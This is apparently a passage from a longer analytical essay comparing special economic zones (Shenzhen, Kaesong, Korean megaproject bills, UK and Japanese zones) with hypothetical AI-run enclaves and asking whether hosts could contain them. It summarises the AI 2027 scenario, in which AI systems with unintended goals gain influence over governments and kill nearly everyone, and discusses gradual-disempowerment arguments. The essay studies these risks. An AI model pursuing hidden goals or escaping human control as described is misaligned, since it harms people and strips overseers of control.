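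There are also complaints of favouritism. In 프레시안's *서왕진 "민주당이 尹정부때 반대한 '69시간제'를 재추진?…초광역특구법은 재벌 특혜법"*, Seo Wang-jin, a politician from a smaller party, says one clause on company shareholdings currently fits only SK hynix. He doesn't object to faster permits, which his own party's rival bill includes.

Electricity may be harder to arrange than permits. Jeong estimates that the new chip factories and data centres would need about 40 gigawatts of extra power, in a country where demand peaks at roughly 100 gigawatts. He opposes the projects, and his total includes 18.4 gigawatts for data centres, more than twice the government's target for 2029. Even half his estimate would equal about a fifth of the country's peak demand.

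By the beginning of December the bill was still far from becoming law. 신 reports in *초광역권전략산업특구 특위 구성 결의안…與 주도로 국회 본회의 통과* that on 5 November the National Assembly voted to set up an 18-member special committee to examine it, with a term ending on 31 January 2027. A week later the Democratic Party's leader promised to pass the bill within the year. But on 27 November 정 (2026) complained in *1600조 투자 풀어줄 법, 150일째 심사 첫발도 못 뗐다* that the review had not even begun after 150 days. This is a little unfair, because the 150 days are counted from the announcement of the megaprojects, and the bill was only 38 days old.

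Construction has begun before the law is in place. The government held a ground-breaking ceremony for the projects in the central Chungcheong region on 16 November. Shenzhen's officials also started building first and found the legal basis afterwards, though they had much less money.

A separate bill for Jeonbuk, a province in the south-west, has got further. It would let the governor designate AI clusters, which the national government could then support with infrastructure and training, and would provide for a data-centre complex at Saemangeum, on the coast. 김 (2026), in *전북특별법 개정안, 국회 행안위 통과…새만금 '날개'*, reports that the bill passed its first committee on 2 December. It still needs approval from the judiciary committee and the full Assembly.

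The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones have a narrower purpose. The government announced them in January 2025, beginning with Culham in Oxfordshire, and later named sites in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. It helps developers there get planning permission and connections to the electricity grid, which can otherwise take years. Firms in the zones still follow the country's ordinary employment, customs and company law, so the zones are closer to priority building sites than to Shenzhen or even an export processing zone.

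In both countries, people run the firms that get the permits. A data centre may house very capable AI systems, but its zone status gives them no authority over production or investment. The centre is also likely to have few employees once it is built, so the host country's gains would have to come mostly from taxes, the centre's purchases and whatever domestic firms can do with the computing power.

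### Machines without a driver

Japan's new zone deals with a much smaller problem. A robot tractor can steer itself, but under Japanese law someone must sit in it whenever it uses a public road, for example to get from the shed to a field. Jiji Press' *Japan to Designate AI Agriculture Special Zones in Hokkaido* reports that on 10 September 2026 the government decided to designate 19 municipalities in Tokachi, a region of large farms on the northern island of Hokkaido, as national strategic special zones. Driverless tractors will be able to use the roads there in a convoy with a truck or other vehicle that has a person in it, so a farmer moving five tractors together will need one driver instead of five.

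The government will also simplify the procedures for spraying pesticides from drones and ease the rules on building the communications network that unmanned machines need. Japan has relaxed a rule about where a person has to sit, but farmers will still run their farms, including deciding what to plant and whether to buy another tractor.

The zone is a sensible place to try the rule, because Tokachi's farms are large and have more to gain than most from moving several tractors at once. But a good result there would not show that the rule suits a crowded district of small farms.

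South Korea is making similar changes without confining them to zones. Its government plans to publish a guideline in early 2027 on when factories may use mobile robots without a fence around them. It is also changing the parking rules for data centres, which currently count the floor space of server rooms and cooling equipment as if people worked there. It will trial remotely supervised driverless cars in one place, Gwangju, from 2028, after consulting the taxi trade.

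Argentina's bill on "non-human corporations" comes closer to the idea of AI running a business, but it concerns a legal status rather than a place. As with Mexico's maquiladoras, there would be no enclosed area for the state to control. A state that wanted to limit such companies would have to use registration, licences and rules on what they may own.

### The zones in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, describes zones in which AI directs production. It imagines month by month how AI might overtake people at nearly everything, and it has two endings. In one, a fictional American company keeps using an AI system after its researchers find signs that the system has goals they didn't intend. In the other, the company shuts the system down and builds safer ones, and people stay in control.

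The zones play their largest part in the ending where the company carries on. By mid-2028 the American and Chinese governments are rushing to build weapons, and each creates a network of special economic zones for new factories and laboratories. The governments waive the usual rules in the zones, and AI acts as "central planner". People who have lost their jobs elsewhere move in for the very high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and smart glasses on how to assemble each factory.

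Some of the output goes to consumers and some to the armed forces, but most goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. A year later the zones are overcrowded, and governments around the world create more. By early 2030 machines have filled those too, along with large parts of the ocean, and the only space left is where people live. By then the AI systems have enough influence over governments and the media to easily get permission to expand there, and a few months later they kill nearly everyone.

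Both governments also create zones in the safer ending, starting in February 2028, and fill them with robot factories just as eagerly. So in the scenario, governments create the zones because of military rivalry and the wish to build quickly, while the catastrophe results from the AI systems' goals.

Earlier in the story, in mid-2026, China creates another zone. It builds a huge data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station and gathers its best AI researchers there, in guarded offices and housing. This "Centralized Development Zone" is meant to protect secrets from spies, almost the opposite of the purpose of ordinary zones, which is to attract foreign firms.

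*AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year if it had to make everything for itself. Shenzhen's industry grew fairly close to that pace in its early years, at least in money terms, but then slowed. Suppose a zone began with the small share of national output that Shenzhen's industry had in 1984 and doubled every year while the rest of the country grew by 3 per cent a year. It would make up half the economy after nine years. If its growth rate were instead ten percentage points higher than the rest of the country's, that would take 60 years.

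The estimate rests partly on a comparison with a car factory. Tesla's plant in Shanghai makes about 750,000 cars a year, weighing around 1.5 million tons in total. The building and its equipment probably weigh well under a million tons. If a factory can produce more than its own weight in complicated machinery within a year, perhaps a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself in less than a year.

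This is a useful rough check, but the Shanghai plant assembles cars from steel, batteries and chips made by other firms, and the comparison leaves out the weight of those firms' mills, mines and power stations. An economy that had to reproduce all of those would take longer. However, the scenario also assumes that AI would design better factories than any that exist now, which would shorten the time.

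Trade with the human economy makes the zones in the scenario grow faster than they could alone, especially at the beginning. At first, the robot economy needs materials and parts that it cannot yet make, and people have plenty to sell. Later it can make more for itself, and it needs more than people could supply. By late 2029 only a few human industries still have anything to offer, such as finding old equipment and selling it for scrap. The zones' backward linkages (their purchases from local suppliers) are therefore strong at first and then weaken, whereas those at Masan and Penang grew over time.

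Much of the early growth would also displace existing production. American factories make about a million cars a month. In the safer ending, the company buys a tenth of these factories and converts them, which might yield 100,000 robots a month. A statistician would record a new robot industry in the zones, but the country would have lost a tenth of its car production.

The scenario's timetable depends on such conversions. Only about 20 months pass between the zones' creation and the point when they are full. An economy that doubles every year grows a little more than threefold in that time. *AI 2027* says that growth in its story speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly thirtyfold, from today's doubling every twenty years. At that rate, an economy doubles every seven or eight months and still grows only about sixfold in 20 months. Either the zones start out very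 large because they take over much existing industry, or their growth must speed up even more.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario their best guess at one possible future. They say they are much less sure about events after 2026, and compare predicting AI systems cleverer than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In November 2025 they added a note to clarify their dates. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches people generally, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also pointed readers to newer forecasts. The note does not change the account of the zones or the estimate of their doubling time.

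### How fast robots could multiply

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) look more closely at the growth itself. They work at Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, and they call the paper a rough research note, with less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They don't discuss special zones. They describe three stages in what happens to physical production once AI can do people's mental work.

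| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Tentative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, on instructions from AI | Output rises about tenfold, once |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale | Physical capacity might eventually double in days or weeks |

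A zone could become an AI-run enclave in the first of these stages, while still full of human workers. AI would watch them through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and plan the work of whole factories. The tenfold gain comes from multiplying three guesses. Better advice might double workers' productivity, better organisation might triple firms' productivity, and the number of manual workers might double as people lost their office jobs. The product is twelve, which the paper rounds to about ten.

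Multiplying the two guessed gains probably counts part of the same advantage twice, since some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials to produce twice as much. Even a threefold rise would be enormous by the standards of any zone, but it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

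Growth could become self-reinforcing once robots can make more robots. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. They think that with present-day machinery and unlimited AI planning, it might double in about a year, "rather than a month or a decade".

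Davidson and Hadshar also expect the stock of robots to grow faster over time, since manufacturers usually get cheaper at making a thing as they make more of it. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Evidence from other industries varies widely, but they think the stock of robots would probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

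That range makes a large difference to how long the stock would take to grow a thousandfold. At a steady one doubling a year, it would take ten years. If the growth rate doubled after every five doublings of the stock, it would take seven and a half years. With a rate increase after every three doublings, it would take between five and five and a half years, and after every one, it would take two years. The paper looks to biology for the eventual limit on growth. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, so it seems physically possible for something fairly complex to reproduce that fast. This doesn't show that anything could do this and also rebuild a modern economy.

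*AI 2027* and *The Industrial Explosion* both give an initial doubling time of about a year, but their estimates are not independent. *AI 2027* refers readers to an earlier Forethought report on the same subject and says it basically agrees with that report. Both estimates also start from today's factories and then allow for better ones. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than if one had started from different evidence.

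Davidson and Hadshar think it unlikely that shortages of raw materials would stop the process, since economies have always found substitutes or new sources, but they say the question needs more research. Delay might be a bigger obstacle than shortage. Preparing an industrial estate for semiconductors in South Korea takes more than ten years, and the government hopes to cut that to five by handling permits, compensation and design at the same time. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in those five years. To keep to that pace, AI systems would have to speed up construction, power supply and the approval of new sites as well as the factories, or the host would have to stop requiring approval.

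## Whether the history of zones carries over to an AI-run enclave

A government that issues building permits and grid connections should be able to decide how large an AI-run enclave becomes, though it might lose too much by refusing them, or the enclave might grow without its help. Zones offer evidence both that governments can keep this control and that they can lose it.

The case for expecting a bounded enclave has three premises:

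1. An AI-run enclave needs inputs from its host.
2. Whoever controls those inputs can limit the enclave.
3. Most special economic zones have stayed contained.

If these hold, a host can keep an AI-run enclave bounded. The case for expecting transformation goes like this:

1. An AI-run enclave grows faster than any zone has.
2. Rival countries and the host's own firms have to copy it or lose to it.
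3. The host's government comes to depend on its revenue.

If these hold, the boundary gives way.

Both conclusions could be true of the same enclave. China could have closed Shenzhen in 1985 without much harm to the national economy, but it kept the zone open and spread the zone's rules to other places. The two sides disagree mostly about how long a host would keep the power to refuse, and whether it would use that power in time.

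### What the enclave needs from its host

An enclave would need land, electricity, cooling water, chips and minerals, as well as builders until robots can do their work. It might also need people outside it to use what it makes. *Lab vs. Life*, which compares *AI 2027* with its critics, points out that AI in that scenario overtakes people while still relatively isolated in a research laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI improves mainly through use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint paper, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason.

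If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an enclave cut off from its host would lose both its sales and the experience its systems learn from. No garment zone depended on its host in that way. But if the systems can learn enough in laboratories, the host can withhold only physical inputs.

The enclave might also learn to make those inputs itself, and land may be the only one it could never make. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on this possibility, including Scott Alexander's idea of automated corporations that form a self-sufficient sector of the economy. Zones provide no precedent. After fourteen years, Masan still imported $46 of materials for every $100 of output because buying them was cheaper than making them. An AI-run enclave would have the same reason to trade, at least for a while, but it would bargain from a stronger position if it could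 do without the trade.

### Whether land, power, chips and minerals can replace labour

Zones needed workers, which gave hosts some power over them. The inputs that an AI-run enclave needs would work differently.

| Input | Who usually controls it | What happens if supply stops | How the enclave might cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The host's government and landowners | Existing sites keep working but cannot expand | Buy firms that already have sites |
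| Electricity | The host's grid operator and regulators | Most work stops at once | Build its own power stations |
| Chips | A few manufacturers, often abroad | Existing machines run until they fail | Get more work out of each chip |
| Minerals | Countries with mines and refineries | Output of new equipment slows | Stockpile, recycle or find substitutes |

Electricity comes closest to labour, since cutting it off has an immediate effect. South Korea cut off the power at Kaesong. But AI companies have already begun to secure their own supply. Amazon, for example, bought a nuclear-powered data centre in Pennsylvania for $650 million (Carvalho 2025, *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*). A government can still order a private power station to shut down, but if the owner refuses, the government has to send people to enforce the order.

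Most hosts don't make advanced chips, and many have few of the necessary minerals. The second premise of the case for boundedness, that whoever controls these inputs can limit the enclave, may well be true, but a foreign government with different interests from the host's may control them. The Oxford economist Carvalho thinks minerals could be almost the only bargaining power poorer countries have left.

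A threat against any one site is also weaker when software runs the enclave. Kulveit and colleagues note that people can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and run it anywhere. When Kaesong closed, the firms there lost their machines and stock. If an AI-run enclave with copies of its systems in another country were closed, it would lose its buildings but keep nearly everything its systems had learned.

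Labour also gave ordinary people power. The Chinese workers who went on strike in Hong Kong in 1925 did not need a ministry's permission. People who want to cut off an enclave's electricity have to persuade a government to do it, and the government may prefer to keep collecting the enclave's taxes. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as the main danger. They argue that states and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. If that need disappeared, people could lose influence over both without any AI system seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

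The enclave might even be able to go on strike against its host. Carvalho writes that once businesses rely on a few companies' AI systems, those companies could withhold them, which would be equivalent to a national strike. A government that cut off the enclave's power might shut down its own banks and hospitals. Carvalho thinks this threat would mostly disappear if capable AI became cheap enough to develop and run anywhere. He considered that more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, but still far from certain.

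### How much time a limit buys

Suppose an AI-run enclave starts with 1 per cent of its host's output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the host grows by 3 per cent a year. In the formula for a zone's share of output, ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) is then ln 99, or 4.60, and the continuous growth rates are ln 2, or 0.693, for the enclave and 0.030 for the rest of the host. The enclave reaches half of total output after 4.60/(0.693 − 0.030), or about 7 years.

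Now suppose the enclave needs something that only the host can supply, and the host lets the supply grow by 10 per cent a year. If output can grow no faster than the supply, the enclave's continuous growth rate is 0.095, and it needs about 70 years.

| Enclave's share of output | Years if it doubles yearly | Years if it grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 36 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 70 |
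| 90% | 10.2 | 103 |

A limit would give a generation of voters and officials time to watch the enclave grow and change their minds about it. Without one, government at its ordinary pace is too slow. In 2008 China gave firms on low tax rates five years to adjust to the standard rate. If a host gave the same notice to an enclave that had reached 10 per cent of output and was doubling yearly, the enclave would produce about 75 per cent of output when the five years ended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

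One of the two ways round the limit is efficiency. If the supply grows by 10 per cent a year and the enclave also produces 30 per cent more from each unit every year, its output grows by 43 per cent a year and reaches half in 14 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running an AI model at a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. Steel and concrete are not getting cheaper nearly that fast, so a limit on electricity or chips would restrain robot factories much better than software.

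The other is to absorb existing firms. In Carvalho's scenario, governments exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data because they want growth and fear foreign rivals. This creates what he calls a parallel economic sphere, with lighter regulation and cheaper capital than the rest of the economy. The AI companies buy up energy suppliers, chipmakers and landowners, while their customers and other suppliers find it more profitable to move inside too.

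Suppose firms that produce 2 per cent of the rest of the host's output moved into the enclave each year, taking their land and power contracts with them. Even if the enclave otherwise grew by only 10 per cent a year, it would reach half of total output in 19 years instead of the 70 it would take without them. Most of that output would come from firms that had moved, but the enclave's rules would still govern half the economy. For its limit to work, the host therefore has to control which firms can join the enclave as well as how much electricity the enclave uses.

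### Thousands of contained zones and one Shenzhen

Shenzhen is a poor guide to what an AI-run enclave would become, because it is well known for how it turned out. It is one of more than 5,000 zones, and even Shantou, which received similar privileges at the same time, grew no faster than the rest of its province. The fact that a government has created a zone is not enough reason to expect another Shenzhen.

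Counting all zones can also understate the chance that a fast-growing one will transform its host. The worldwide total includes some that have been nearly empty for decades. These stayed contained because nothing in them grew, so they aren't evidence of whether a host could contain a zone that did grow. To take invented numbers, suppose that 50 zones out of 5,000 grew much faster than their hosts for decades, and that 10 of these transformed the host. The chance of transformation would be 0.2 per cent for zones in general but 20 per cent for fast-growing ones. An AI-run enclave that doubled every year would clearly be one of the fast-growing ones. There are no agreed figures for either group, so the true chance could be much lower or higher.

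The zones are also not independent cases. Nearly half are in China, and many of those exist because the government extended to other places what it had first allowed in Shenzhen and the other early zones. It would be a mistake to count each of them as another zone whose effects stayed contained, because they are themselves a result of the early zones' policies spreading. The later zones also brought smaller benefits than the early ones, so a country's first AI-run enclave might have more in common with Shenzhen in 1980 than with a later industrial park.

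The most relevant cases are the few in which a host tried to contain a growing zone or foreign enclave. Shenzhen's fence did not stop the zone's rules from spreading beyond it, but the Qing government largely confined foreign merchants to the treaty ports, and North Korea kept Kaesong from changing factories elsewhere in the country. These cases show that a host can contain an enclave, but not that it usually does when the enclave does well.

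### What people outside would and would not receive

Wages were the main benefit of most zones, and an AI-run enclave would pay few of them. In the earlier example of a zone with 20,000 workers, which uses Peter Warr's method, the host gained 10 million dollars a year and spent 8 million. Without the workers, it would lose the 6 million in higher wages and, because firms would need less local currency, 2 million of the foreign exchange gains. Its gains would fall to 2 million while its costs stayed at 8 million, so it would lose 6 million a year unless it collected at least that much in tax. Tax contributed little in the zones Warr studied.

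The host could ask the enclave to buy more from local firms. The Yanacocha mine in Peru raised nearby incomes this way, although it employed few people. But the benefit would last only as long as local people could supply something the enclave's machines could not make more cheaply.

Zones also taught workers skills they could use elsewhere. An AI-run enclave would have few such workers, and an outsider who studied its methods might not understand them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work at a speed and scale that people cannot closely oversee, in an economy that might become too complex for people to understand.

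If students expect AI to take over a skill before they can earn much from it, they may also stop trying to learn it, and firms have less reason to train them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and Carvalho makes a similar argument. Such disinvestment would be the opposite of what happened in Korea and Penang, where local people became more capable while the zones operated. But some skills may become more valuable. Narayanan expects most future work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, and people who did this for an enclave could take what they learned elsewhere.

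All of this suggests that the enclave might get richer while people outside gained little. Software, however, makes it easier for the gains to spread. Shenzhen's factories needed roads and a port, and its rules spread because officials chose to copy them. A company outside an AI-run enclave could start renting the enclave's systems over the internet within an afternoon. It would not have to understand how they worked, so even a method that nobody outside could learn might spread quickly. But the company would be a customer rather than a competitor, and its supplier could raise the price or cut it off.

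Customs posts would do little to control this. Hainan's inspectors can check goods bound for the mainland, but firms can send a factory design or a set of accounts over the internet. A government could block the connections, as China blocks many foreign websites. It would then have to decide which services to allow, and firms that wanted the blocked ones would look for ways round the ban.

### Whether it would outpace every zone

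Shenzhen's industry at first came fairly close to doubling every year in money terms, but its growth slowed as land and labour became expensive. An enclave with few workers would at least avoid rising wages, so its fast growth might last longer.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the growth could be very fast. It estimates that each year the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold and the systems become about ten times as efficient. Together these could multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Once AI systems did as much research as people, the paper expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Output need not grow as fast as research effort, however, and the paper expects slower progress in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such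 as drug development.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take almost the opposite view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They hold that AI affects society when people put it to use, not when researchers develop it, and that better AI cannot by itself remove the obstacles outside it. In his slides, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which required firms to reorganise their work. He cites estimates that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are early, but they are not his only reason for expecting the full effects to take decades.

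This view fits zones less well. Many of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are laws, habits and old ways of organising work. Governments create zones to suspend some of those laws, and a firm that builds on an empty site has no old factory to rearrange. Shekou's managers changed how they hired years before state factories did. Slow change elsewhere might therefore widen the gap between the enclave and its host without holding the enclave back much.

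Some obstacles would remain, since power stations take years to build and customers outside the enclave would still adopt its products at their own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer their view as both prediction and advice. They think many limits on AI should lie outside the systems themselves, so they could consistently oppose the exemptions that would let an AI-run enclave grow so fast.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits constrain its progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, objects instead that a slow change can still be unlike any earlier one. This seems right. An enclave that grew by 10 per cent a year for 70 years would reach half of its host's output, which is too large to call contained. The host would still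 have to act, though slow growth would give it more time.

### Whether others must copy it or lose

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm that keeps strict human oversight will lose to competitors that hand decisions to AI. Governments face the same pressure because they fear falling behind other countries. Chinese cities behaved similarly when they competed for foreign factories with tax breaks and cheap land.

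In other host economies, some firms survived without copying the zones. Protected manufacturers in Mauritius and the Dominican Republic kept making goods for the home market while zone firms exported, and tariffs and export requirements kept the two groups from competing. A host could similarly let an AI-run enclave sell abroad while keeping most of its products out of the home market.

Such protection might preserve jobs for a while, but people would pay more for goods that their own country was making cheaply for foreigners. The host's other exporters would still have to compete with the enclave's products abroad. Protection would become more expensive as the enclave improved. Voters might accept it if the enclave's car cost 10 per cent less than a human-made one, but they would be less patient if it cost 90 per cent less.

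No government can protect itself from foreign rivals just by closing its own market. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies. They see such limits mostly as stopgaps that depend on international coordination. The global minimum tax suggests that such coordination is possible, but the later exemption for American corporate groups shows how an agreement can weaken.

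Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that strengthens the trend. In their account, AI gains economic power, which brings political power, and so on, with little resistance. Jedlička expects people to organise against it and countries to adopt AI at different speeds. The history of zones has many examples of such opposition. Madagascar's president fell amid protests over a plan to lease farmland to a foreign company, and Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera. But opposition can also fail. Shenzhen's labour contracts became national law despite senior leaders' doubts about the zone's methods.

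Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They could add that people whose work nobody needs cannot win much by striking. Jedlička's account of timing offers a good reply. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. Opposition would then begin while the enclave was small and still needed people, so it would have a much better chance of succeeding.

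### Whether the state would come to depend on it

Guangdong's reliance on revenue from Shenzhen shows that a government can come to depend on a zone. Most zones never created this dependence, because they were small and often paid little tax. An AI-run enclave that paid few wages would give its host a strong reason to tax it, since the host would otherwise gain very little. As tax revenue from the enclave grew, the host would depend on it more.

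Suppose the enclave produces half of the country's output, and the government collects 10 per cent of the enclave's output in tax and 20 per cent of everyone else's. A third of the government's revenue then comes from the enclave, and it would lose that third at once if it closed the enclave. Carvalho thinks the pressure would be even greater, because people who lost their jobs would stop paying income tax and start needing welfare. The government would have to strike a deal with the AI companies, and they would gain a say in how it spent the money.

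A careful government could resist this by saving the revenue instead of spending it, as Norway has done with much of its oil money. It could then afford to close the enclave for some years. That takes unusual discipline, especially if many people are out of work.

There might also be little revenue to depend on. An AI company could hold its patents and software in a tax haven and charge its local subsidiary for their use, leaving almost no profit in the host country. Carvalho also imagines a rich family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and pays tax at several points before it can spend the money on food and servants. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and cleaned its house, it would sell nothing, and there would be no transactions to tax. Carvalho presents his whole scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

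A host government could come to depend heavily on an enclave's taxes while the enclave stayed separate from the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Oil industries often employ few local people and remain enclaves for decades, yet the governments that live on them need their citizens' cooperation less. If a host taxed an AI-run enclave and used the proceeds to pay everyone an income, the payments would replace lost wages. But people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, even if the enclave never expanded beyond its original boundary.
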